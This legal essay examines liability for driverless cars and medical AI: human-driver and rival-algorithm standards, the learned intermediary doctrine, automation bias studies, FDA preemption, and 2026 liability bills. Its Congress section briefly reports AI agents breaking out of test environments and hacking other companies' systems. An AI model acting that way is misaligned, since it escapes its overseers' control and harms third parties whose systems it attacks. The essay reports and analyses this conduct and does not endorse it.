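Koopman and Widen propose negligence to make claims easier, whereas Abbott proposes it to reduce manufacturers' liability. They differ because they start from different ideas of current product liability. Abbott compares negligence with liability that is strict in practice as well as in name. Most American claims about designs already involve much of the same proof as a negligence claim, plus a search for a better design, so Koopman and Widen seem closer to what injured people face.

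Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, makes the usual distinction between negligence, which concerns how the manufacturer performed, and strict liability, which concerns how the product performed. A duty of care for computer drivers blurs this distinction because it judges the product's performance by a standard written for people. It also addresses Duffourc's complaint that the law has no standards of behaviour for products.

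In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe on average as human drivers. To show why the average matters, he imagines a city where every car drives as well as a typical 18-year-old. There might be no specific fault for a recall to fix, yet the roads could become more dangerous, because most drivers today are older and many of them compensate for young drivers' mistakes. The car must also avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would, obey the rules of the road unless a reasonable driver would depart from them, and do nothing that would count as negligence in a person. It must meet each requirement, however well it scores on the others.

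*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes incidents that average safety figures would hide. One driverless taxi hit the back of an articulated bus because its software was tracking the front half and disregarding the rear. Another entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine that had its siren and lights on. Human drivers make all of these kinds of mistakes, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge, but they are usually liable for them. US safety regulators also assess faults individually. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA has not historically considered a vehicle's overall risk when deciding whether it has a safety defect, and it has treated Waymo the same way.

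### The Cruise dragging, step by step

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman identifies five things the taxi should have done better and compares each with what a person might have done.

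| What the taxi did | Comparison with a human driver |
|---|---|
| It accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, on the prediction that she would be gone in time | Probably a breach of California's road rules, but the human driver alongside did the same |
| It registered the other car hitting her but did not respond until she appeared in its own lane | Barely defensible, and only for a person who was not watching the next lane |
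| It hit her at nearly full speed, although it had time to stop first | About as good as a person who waited until she was in the lane, since stopping required faster reactions than an alert driver has |
| Neither the taxi nor its support team called the emergency services | A person in shock might leave the call to a passer-by, as happened |
| It lost track of her under the car and drove off again | No reasonable driver would do this |

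The last failure is the easiest to judge. A human driver would have remembered that the woman had been on the bonnet a few seconds earlier and would have felt the wheels going over something large. Cruise could not blame the other driver for the dragging, since it happened after the taxi had stopped. Under a human driver's duty of care, Cruise would at least have had to pay for the injuries the dragging added.

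At the crosswalk, a human driver and the driverless taxi made the same mistake. The taxi might have met a standard based on what people typically do, but the law requires drivers to act as a careful person would, so both probably fell short. "As good as a human driver" can therefore mean as good as a typical driver or as good as a careful one, and manufacturers' figures usually refer to the typical driver.

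A human standard is too lenient for the impact itself. The taxi could have stopped in time when no person could have, so judging it by human ability would excuse a collision it was able to prevent. The Uber crash in Tempe raised the same problem. A claimant in such a case would have a stronger argument under the risk-utility test, where the alternative design is a taxi that uses the reaction time it already has.

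In this essay, Koopman mostly predicts how the public will react to crashes. Koopman expects people who read about a crash to ask whether they would have avoided it, and to give the company almost no credit for crashes that never happened. Koopman also expects plenty of hindsight in their answers, and notes that most drivers think they are better than average. Jurors come from the same public, so the prediction matters for trials too, but it does not show that the public's way of judging a crash is the right way to judge a defect.

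Cruise had claimed that its cars crashed far less often than human ride-hail drivers. It settled with the injured woman, so no court had to decide whether those figures were a defense to her claim. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### The British standard

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human standard for self-driving cars. Before the government authorises a car to drive itself on roads in Great Britain, it must be satisfied that the car can do so safely and legally, and it must take account of a statement of safety principles. The Act requires those principles to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer than they would be without the authorised cars.

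The wording resembles that of British driving offences, which measure a motorist against a competent and careful driver. This standard is stricter than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes bad drivers as well as good ones. But the Act refers to a "level of safety", which could mean the crash rate of careful drivers, an average over a better group of people. It could also mean that the car should do what a careful driver would do in each situation. Applying the first reading requires a crash rate for careful drivers, which Waymo lacks.

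The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025. It also brought forward small pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, and aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The standard governs whether a car may drive itself on the road. It does not replace the test of defect in injury claims, although a British court deciding what safety people are entitled to expect would probably give it some weight.

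### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Jurors can disagree about what a careful driver would have done in the second before a crash. In 2022 Waymo published a model meant to calculate the answer. It simulates a driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the developing danger. Waymo's researchers fitted the model's response times to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Response time is measured from the moment the situation stops matching what a driver would have expected, so the model allows for people reacting at different speeds to a car that swerves suddenly and one that drifts gradually. The simulated driver then brakes or steers about as hard as people do in emergencies.

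A simplified example shows how such a model can settle an argument about one crash. A car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The reference driver takes one second to start braking, travelling 13.4 metres in that time, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Braking to a stop takes another 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) metres, or 12.8 metres. The reference driver therefore needs 26.2 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 9 miles per hour. A driverless car that hits the pedestrian at 20 miles per hour has done worse than an attentive person, while one that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard stops more than five metres before reaching the pedestrian.

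Waymo reported that in simulations of fatal crashes, its software avoided 75% of the collisions, while the reference driver, a model of a driver who is always attentive, avoided 62.5%. No real person is always attentive, so the model is a demanding standard for the part of driving it covers.

Waymo also used the model after one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, while an attentive human driver would, by the model's estimate, have hit the child at about 14. If those figures are right, the car reacted much better than an attentive driver would have.

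They do not show that the car drove as a careful person would have. The calculation begins when the child appears, and a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might already have been going more slowly. Koopman lists failing to drive more cautiously near schools and playgrounds among the patterns that can make a car unacceptable despite a good average. The model also assumes that the driver has understood the scene, so it helps little with recognition errors such as driving between the cones of a closed lane, though a jury would hardly need a calculation to judge those. Because Waymo built the model used to judge its own crashes, a court would want an independent expert to run it.

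### Where each comparison fails

A bus driver who runs a red light after 30 years without a crash still has to pay for a passenger's injuries. In American courts, the jury usually won't hear about the 30 years, because the rules of evidence generally exclude good character as proof of how someone acted on a particular day. The passenger's claim is about that one drive, and the driver's earlier care did not protect the passenger.

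Defenders of the fleet comparison can answer that a human driver makes a new choice at every junction, while the manufacturer made one decision, to release the software. Nobody there decided to hit the lorry, and the release covered all billion miles, so it seems fair to judge that decision by what happened over all of them.

This is a good answer for a driver but a poor one for an employer. A taxi company with 4,000 human drivers is liable when one of them drives carelessly at work, even if it hired and trained that driver well and its fleet has the best safety record in the city. The company made no decision at the junction either. Letting a driverless taxi company rely on its average safety record would give it a defence that a competitor with human drivers lacks.

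Juries have resisted similar defences. In the 1990s, General Motors faced suits over pickup trucks whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame and could catch fire in a side impact. The company argued that the trucks were safer overall than most vehicles. Marchant and Lindor report that this argument had little effect on juries, one of which awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, courts have generally excluded figures comparing the risks with those of snowmobiles and motorcycles, unless the claimant brought up statistics first. A comparison between driverless cars and human drivers on the same streets is more relevant, so a manufacturer has a better chance of getting its figures admitted. The figures might well help, since the claimants in one all-terrain vehicle case appealed even though they had won,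 because the jury had heard such a comparison.

Geistfeld's version has its own problem with learned systems. It protects manufacturers only when the car is "fully functioning" and leaves them strictly liable for programming errors. But when a trained model misses a white lorry, the code may contain no error. If that miss counts as a programming error, manufacturers lose the protection in the cases where they most need it. Otherwise, the passenger gets nothing for a mistake that no careful driver would have made.

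The human standard is better for the passenger and less of a threat to manufacturers than the incentive argument suggests. Suppose a careful person would have avoided eight of the imagined car's 20 injuries, the five from strange errors and three from ordinary lapses. The manufacturer would pay 1.6 cents a mile, compared with 12 cents for human drivers. Crashes that never happen produce no claims, so the company benefits from its good record without having to prove it in court.

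Within a single case, however, the company gets no credit for its overall safety record, which can distort its choices. For example, an update might make the car brake earlier for pedestrians, preventing ten collisions a year that no human driver could have avoided but causing one rear-end crash that a careful driver would not have caused. Under the human standard, the company was never liable for the ten collisions but would be liable for the new crash, so it would save money by leaving the update out. Courts would need to keep the risk-utility test alongside the human standard, so that a pedestrian hit by a car without the update could sue over its absence.

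The human standard also requires a person who does the same task. Chagal-Feferkorn argues that algorithms that replace professional judgment should generally have to meet the professionals' standard of reasonableness. That suits a program that reads chest scans, since radiologists do the same work. It is little help with a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from a photograph of the retina, which no doctor can do by eye. A court would have no human performance to compare with the program's, so it would have to rely on the program's overall accuracy or on a rival program.

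### Comparing algorithms with each other

Comparing a system with its rivals avoids the question of what a person would have done, but it may be too harsh. In *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* (2019), the French law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti objects that every algorithm except the best could then be defective. Wagner prefers this comparison to one with people, but raises the same concern in Oxford Law Blogs. A manufacturer with a slightly worse algorithm would bear the full cost of its crashes while the manufacturer with the best one paid nothing, and Wagner finds it hard to see how fair competition could survive.

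Suppose three companies sell driverless cars that injure 10, 12 and 20 people per billion miles, against 100 for human drivers. If only the best system is free of defects, the second company pays $24 million for its 12 injuries and the first pays nothing, although their cars are almost equally safe. The second company could also become liable overnight because a competitor released an update. If these payments drove it out of business, the public would lose a car eight times safer than a human driver.

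The objection is strongest against a rule that makes a company pay for all its crashes once a rival does better. Existing law is less severe. The European directive does not treat a better rival as proof of a defect, and under the American alternative-design test a competitor's secret software may not count as available. Even if it does, the claimant can recover only for an injury that the competitor's software would have prevented. If the leading system would have prevented only two of the second company's 12 injuries, the company owes compensation for at most those two.

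But to identify those two, someone has to run the leader's software on reconstructions of the second company's crashes. The leader has little reason to allow this, since the results could expose its own weaknesses and would mostly help people suing somebody else. Regulators could solve part of the problem by making every company run its software on the same set of reconstructed crashes. A court could then compare a car with the typical system on the market as well as the best one, and a car would no longer be defective just because its software was second best.

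## When a warned professional stands between maker and patient

A driverless car acts alone, but a program that reads chest scans usually gives its results to a radiologist, who decides what to tell the patient. Suppose the program marks a scan "no tumour" when it plainly shows one, the radiologist accepts the result, and the cancer goes untreated for a year. The developer can answer that it warned the radiologist that the program makes mistakes, and that the radiologist was there to catch them, which no car maker could say to the lorry passenger.

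In the United States, this answer relies on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, not the patient.

### A doctrine that began by helping a patient

The phrase comes from a federal appeals court ruling that later courts usually date to 1966, reprinted in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967). Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug doctors often prescribed for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. Only a small percentage of users suffered this side effect, and nobody could predict which ones.

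Sterling Drug argued that it had no duty to warn about a danger to a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for ordinary retail products, because a warning about an allergy is useless to customers who don't know they have it. The appeals court upheld Cornish's $80,000 judgment because it thought prescription drugs were different. A doctor who knows the symptoms of a side effect can watch for them, especially when the injury develops slowly.

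The doctor's presence was originally a reason to make the company warn about a rare injury, but later courts used it to limit who must receive the warning. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) lists the usual reasons for this limit: doctors have the knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, deal with the patient directly, and can fit the advice to that patient.

The ruling also stopped Sterling from blaming Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with medical journals. If the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". The developer of the scan reader therefore cannot excuse a poor warning by saying the radiologist should have caught the error. But most courts now require the patient to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did, and a radiologist may honestly testify that it would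 not have.

### When the warning must reach the patient

Section 6(d) of the Third Restatement adopts the doctrine but requires the maker to warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

The standard example is mass vaccination. *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Judge Merrill, 1968) concerned a man who caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass clinic in Montana. No doctor had weighed the risk for him individually, so the court held that the manufacturer had to see that a warning reached him, although the risk was only about one in a million. Similarly, if a hospital screening programme let software clear normal scans without a radiologist looking at them, the developer would have no intermediary to warn.

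Courts disagree about other exceptions. Massachusetts made one for birth control pills in 1985, because women choose them more actively than most drugs and may see the prescriber only once a year. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court held that a company that advertises a drug directly to patients may have to warn them too. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Texas declined to recognise an advertising exception on the facts of the case before it. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in 2007, partly because of direct advertising to patients, but the state's legislature restored it in 2016.

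### Section 6(c) and the design itself

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, point out that lawyers routinely invoke the learned intermediary doctrine when discussing medical AI, although it applies only to claims that a maker failed to warn. A patient who argues that the developer should have built a better scan reader is making a design claim, and even a perfect warning to the radiologist does not by itself defeat that claim.

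For prescription drugs and devices, however, the Third Restatement has a separate design rule that again depends on the doctor's judgment. Under section 6(c), the design is defective only if its risks so outweigh its benefits that no reasonable health professional who knew both would prescribe the product to any class of patients. A drug that is dangerous for almost everyone is therefore not defective in design if it is the right choice for one small group.

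The rule would protect almost any useful diagnostic model. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 100 of every 1,000 lung tumours. With the program they miss 40, but five of those are large, obvious tumours that a radiologist working alone would have seen. The developer could, at little extra cost, have released a version that reduced those five misses to one without causing any others. Four patients then have a good claim under section 2(b), the ordinary design rule, but none under section 6(c), because reasonable doctors would still choose the released version over working without it. A safer version that the developer never released would not change that, but a safer program already on sale might, since doctors might then have no reason to use the worse one.

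Few courts follow section 6(c). The Supreme Court of Nebraska rejected it in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), a case about an acne drug. The court objected that an acne drug and a drug for a deadly disease would get the same protection, however different their value, and that a company could win by finding an expert to testify that its drug had some use for somebody. Nebraska instead kept comment k to section 402A, which excuses the seller of an "unavoidably unsafe" product if the seller prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. In Nebraska, the company has to show that its particular drug deserves this protection. California exempts all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design.

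The strongest reason for section 6(c) is that courts are badly placed to redesign drugs. The legal scholar George Conk criticised the rule because it would excuse a company that sold untreated clotting factor to haemophiliacs when it could have developed a version heat-treated to kill viruses. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the rule, replied that without clinical trials a court cannot know whether a drug that never existed would have been safe and effective.

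That reply is weaker for software. Developers can run a new version of a scan reader on thousands of old scans without putting any patient at risk. They wouldn't learn how doctors would have used the new version, but they would learn far more than anyone can about an untested molecule.

Section 6(c) also assumes that doctors can give a product to the patients it helps and withhold it from those it harms. Doctors often can't do this when a program makes strange errors. The five patients with obvious tumours may have nothing in common that is visible beforehand, so the radiologist can't keep them away from the program. Courts that follow section 6(c) for drugs therefore have good reason not to extend it to diagnostic models.

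### Whether a doctor can check a model nobody can inspect

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article about generative AI in medicine, argues that the doctrine assumes doctors are better placed than the manufacturer to judge what is right for a patient. A busy doctor is worse placed than the developer to notice when a chatbot supports its advice with fluent but invented evidence.

But doctors have never needed to understand everything they prescribe. They used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how the drugs work. They need to know which patients are at risk and what to watch for, and Cornish's doctors could have used both the warning and an eye examination without knowing how the drug damaged the retina. So a doctor's ability to check a model's answer some other way matters more than the ability to inspect its reasons. A radiologist can check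 an answer by looking at the scan, but no doctor can check the retina program's estimate of heart disease risk by eye.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to answer a similar question when it decides which software to regulate. In 2016 Congress excluded some programs that advise health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance it issued in January, a program must meet four conditions to qualify:

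1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth and last condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the program works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It does not expect doctors to have time to review this information when a decision is urgent. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the older language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, but it still considers time pressure under the fourth.

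The scan reader fails the first condition, so it remains a medical device however well its results are explained. The guidance is not binding, and it covers only whether FDA regulates a program, not whether a doctor counts as a learned intermediary in court. But a developer that avoided regulation by promising that doctors could review the program's recommendations would be in an awkward position in court if doctors could not do so.

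Evans and Pasquale argue in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that if a developer meant its software to be transparent and it turns out not to be, the software departs from its intended design and so has a manufacturing defect. To prove this, the patient's lawyer would call the doctor as a witness and ask how the program reached its recommendation. The argument is ingenious but doubtful, because every copy would be equally opaque and the court in *Benavides* rejected a similar argument. A claim that the developer misled the doctor would fit the facts better.

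### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

A professional who can check an answer may not do so. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings in the main set wrong.

The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

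The 27 radiologists are a small group, and they would have made some of these mistakes without the program's suggestions. The wrong ratings were also plausible, and a radiologist might be more likely to notice an absurd one. On the other hand, nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists more reason to be suspicious than a program that is nearly always right would.

Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a kind of error closer to a shortcut. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions shown to participants came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too readily in patients over 80. Some participants also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that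 had influenced the model.

| Help the clinicians received | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations made little difference, even though the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis and should have exposed the biased models. This weakens the idea that a doctor becomes a learned intermediary once the software provides explanations, although clinicians who had trained with such images might do better.

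FDA uses the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and notes that it can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. The patient may then have no successful claim against anyone. The warning claim fails because the developer warned the radiologist, and the malpractice claim may fail because the radiologist did what most careful radiologists would have done with the same program.

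Section 6(d) requires a warning to the patient when professionals cannot reduce the risk. That warning would help even less than one given to the radiologist, since patients can't read their own scans. If neither can use a warning, the patient needs a design defect claim.

### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Doctors also have to consider how a jury would judge a decision to overrule the AI. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI system and the patient was then harmed. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor accepted the advice. Participants judged a doctor who was advised to give standard care as more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting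 the advice and giving standard care brought the doctor no similar benefit.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to imagine themselves as jurors in a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each participant read one version of the case. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
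|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and the jurors learned how often it misses things | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and the jurors learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who overrules a correct alarm therefore looks worse than one who had no AI, while a radiologist who misses what the AI also missed looks no worse, and perhaps slightly better. These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate, so real juries may differ. But a doctor who knew of the results would have a reason to follow the program, especially when it raises an alarm, and the doctrine relies on doctors being willing to disagree with the program. The error rates changed the verdicts a good deal in the brain bleed case, so a developer that publishes its program's error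 rates may help the doctors who use it as well as their patients.

### AI that advises patients directly

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish two ways AI can influence a prescription. In one, the software informs the clinician, for example by flagging a dangerous combination of drugs in a patient's electronic record. The clinician still decides, so the doctrine may protect the developer against failure-to-warn claims. In the other, a chatbot advises the patient with no intermediary, so the developer loses that protection and has a duty to warn the patient directly.

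They cite a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, a blood pressure drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. They write that any prescriber would recognise this risk. This is a strange error by the definition used here. In a 2024 survey they also cite, 21.5% of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it.

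Patients are also less able than doctors to catch such errors. Etkin and Joralemon cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally. A chatbot's warning that it is not a doctor may do little good if its answers read like a doctor's.

Developers usually include such a warning. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith writing for other lawyers who defend manufacturers, expects claimants to argue that a disclaimer is inadequate when the product invites people to upload medical records and ask about symptoms. She also thinks causation may be the developer's best defence, because users often have existing illnesses, consult other sources and fail to seek care. That argument is much weaker when a patient takes two drugs together because a chatbot said it was safe.

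Winston & Strawn ask whether an AI system that replaces the doctor could itself be the learned intermediary. A drug company could then meet its duty by warning the chatbot. This would leave a serious gap in the patient's protection, because a doctor owes the patient a duty of care and can be sued for malpractice for ignoring a warning, while it remains unsettled what a chatbot's developer owes. A court should not accept a chatbot as an intermediary unless its developer takes on the doctor's liability.

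Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may also come to require doctors to ask whether a patient has used a chatbot for advice about medication. Asking takes almost no effort and could have caught the Paxlovid error, but it helps only patients who see a doctor before acting on the advice.

### When federal approval displaces state claims

FDA regulation affects injury claims in two opposite ways. It helps patients establish that medical software is a product. Evans and Pasquale argue that FDA's power over devices covers products but not services, so a state court is unlikely to call software a service once the agency has treated it as a device. This would help the patient whose scan reader wrongly reported "no tumour", a case that *Garcia* left open. Evans and Pasquale also treat the choice of training data as part of the design, so a patient could argue that the developer should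 have used data that better represented people like them.

Regulation can also block a claim, because federal law overrides, or "preempts", state requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. Whether a claim is preempted depends mainly on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older device, without establishing that it was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked claims over a balloon catheter that had gone through premarket approval, a much more demanding review of safety and effectiveness that FDA uses for the riskiest devices (class III).

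Most AI devices have taken the easier route, so Evans and Pasquale conclude that state claims over them can usually go ahead, though high-risk software in class III could be different. Software that FDA places in class II with "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device, falls between the two. FDA published two orders placing software in this category on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera, and its controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. A developer could argue that these controls displace any state claim that would require more. A federal appeals court accepted that argument for tampon warnings in 1997 because FDA had specified what the warnings must contain. The argument is harder to make against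 a claim about training data if the controls don't mention that data.

Tschider (2025) fears in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that patients will lose even without preemption, because courts will assume that FDA reviewed the device properly and that the doctor understood it. The experiments on automation bias give some support to the concern about doctors' understanding.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, gives a reason to preserve the claims. Lawsuits by injured people help regulators learn the risks of a new technology. Sharkey expects FDA to move from approving AI devices before sale towards monitoring them in use, and would rely on product liability to supply information and deter careless design in the meantime. The argument suits strange errors well, since they often appear only after a device has reached thousands of patients. However, many suits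 settle privately before the evidence becomes public, so regulators may learn less from them than Sharkey hopes.

There is not yet much regulation of generative AI to do any displacing. In August 2026, FDA issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper contains 26 questions and is not guidance. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Under FDA's January guidance, software that gives medical recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but chatbot developers say they do not intend their products for diagnosis or treatment.

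### Warning about a failure nobody has seen

A maker has to warn about dangers it knew of or could have known of. In Cornish's case, the first article describing the eye damage appeared in October 1959, almost a year after she began taking Aralen. Sterling added the risk to a product card in 1960 but did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after she stopped. Because doctors did not regularly consult the cards, the jury could find that the warning came too late. A developer that mentions a newly discovered error only in its release notes risks the same finding.

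Even before anyone has seen an error, the developer can describe the gaps in its testing. FDA recommends that developers of decision-support software tell doctors which groups of patients they have not tested it on, and that the software flag missing or unexpected data. If the maker of the melanoma network had not tested the effect of surgical ink, for example, it could have told dermatologists so. Dermatologists could then have photographed moles before marking them, even if no one yet knew that ink caused false alarms.

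Numbers can make such a warning more useful. Suppose a developer tests its program on 1,000 scans of collapsed lungs, and it detects every one. By the rule of three, the program could be missing up to about 0.3% of such cases. But if 950 of those patients already had a chest drain, only 50 were untreated, and the program could be missing up to 6% of untreated cases. A radiologist who knows the 6% figure has a reason to look again at any scan without a drain.

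This works only for groups the developer thought to count. If nobody suspects that chest drains matter, the developer won't sort the scans by them. The developer can then warn only that the program may fail in unexpected ways, which is true of every learned system and doesn't tell the radiologist which scans to doubt. The only safe response would be to read every scan as if the program were not there, which would remove much of the reason for buying it. Courts should give such a warning little weight, because it moves the blame to the radiologist without making the patient any safer.

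## Compensation without proof of a defect

The tests described so far all leave some injured people without compensation. The person hurt by version A's fifth strange error can't recover damages under the risk-utility test, because no acceptable design would have prevented the error. The patient whose radiologist trusted a wrong result may lose against both the radiologist and the developer. Some scholars and campaigners would therefore require the maker to pay for the injuries its product causes, whether or not the product was defective.

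One reason to compensate people without proof of a defect is that a company can be right to sell a product and still owe something to the people it injures. When a government builds a road that thousands will use, it pays the family whose house stood in the way, and the payment doesn't imply that the road was a mistake. Similarly, if a driverless car injures 20 people where human drivers would have injured 100, the benefit to the other 80 does nothing for the 20. But a court that calls the car defective to compensate them implies that it should not have been on the road.

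Another reason is that negligence or a defect can be hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, calls this proof "an impossible burden" when a few companies keep their design, training and safety choices secret (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). That overstates the difficulty for the lorry passenger, who can point to a missing radar, but it is nearly true when retraining is the only plausible fix.

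### Strict liability for the maker

Strict liability in ordinary product law still requires a defect. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck proposed a version that does not, mainly for unexplained crashes. The manufacturer of a driverless car and the makers of its parts would be liable together, so an injured person could collect the whole sum from any of them without showing whose part failed. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, see no need to include the parts makers, because a carmaker and its suppliers can divide such losses by contract.

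The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development of frontier AI models, meaning the most powerful general-purpose ones, an "abnormally dangerous activity". Courts already treat blasting this way, so a company that blasts rock pays for the damage however careful it was. Under the bill, a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

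The bill covers only events that cause at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The lorry passenger's injury falls far below these thresholds, and the bill probably excludes driving software anyway because it exempts models built for a single task.

However, the deaths can come from separate events over twelve months, so a chatbot whose medical errors killed 100 people would qualify even if its advice saved thousands. Whether a developer reaches the threshold also depends on how many users it has. A developer with a billion users and one fatal error per five million users causes 200 deaths and pays for them all. A rival with 50 million users and one fatal error per million causes 50 deaths and owes nothing under the bill, although its model is five times as dangerous to each user. The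 bill is better suited to single disasters. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers product liability more generally but keeps the defect test.

### Proposals in Congress

In autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed several plans to make developers pay for what their models do, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubted that existing law covers such agents.

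- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
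- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

None of these was law in early December. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to removing the need to prove a defect, since developers intend almost none of the harm their models cause. But it targets frontier AI, so it would probably not cover the lorry crash. It might also not cover a patient who took two dangerous drugs together on a chatbot's advice, because the patient would be a user rather than a third party. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as a floor, so states could still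 adopt stricter rules.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes statutes written for particular technologies, arguing that they quickly become outdated and protect established companies, while general common law adapts. This is a fair criticism of the model bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, which could soon cover too many models or too few, but it is a weaker objection to a simple rule about who pays.

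### A fund for driverless cars

Abraham and Rabin model their proposal on workers' compensation. Workers receive payment for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault, but they generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. The equivalent for driverless cars, "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", would be a national fund that manufacturers pay into.

They expect the idea of a defect to become unworkable for these cars. If every manufacturer's software becomes much the same, claimants will struggle to find an alternative design, and constant updates and trade secrets will make the search harder. In one of their examples, a car fails to detect a cyclist against a background of sky and sun, a failure much like the one involving the white lorry. Their forecast of uniform software may prove wrong, but arguing over such failures is still expensive.

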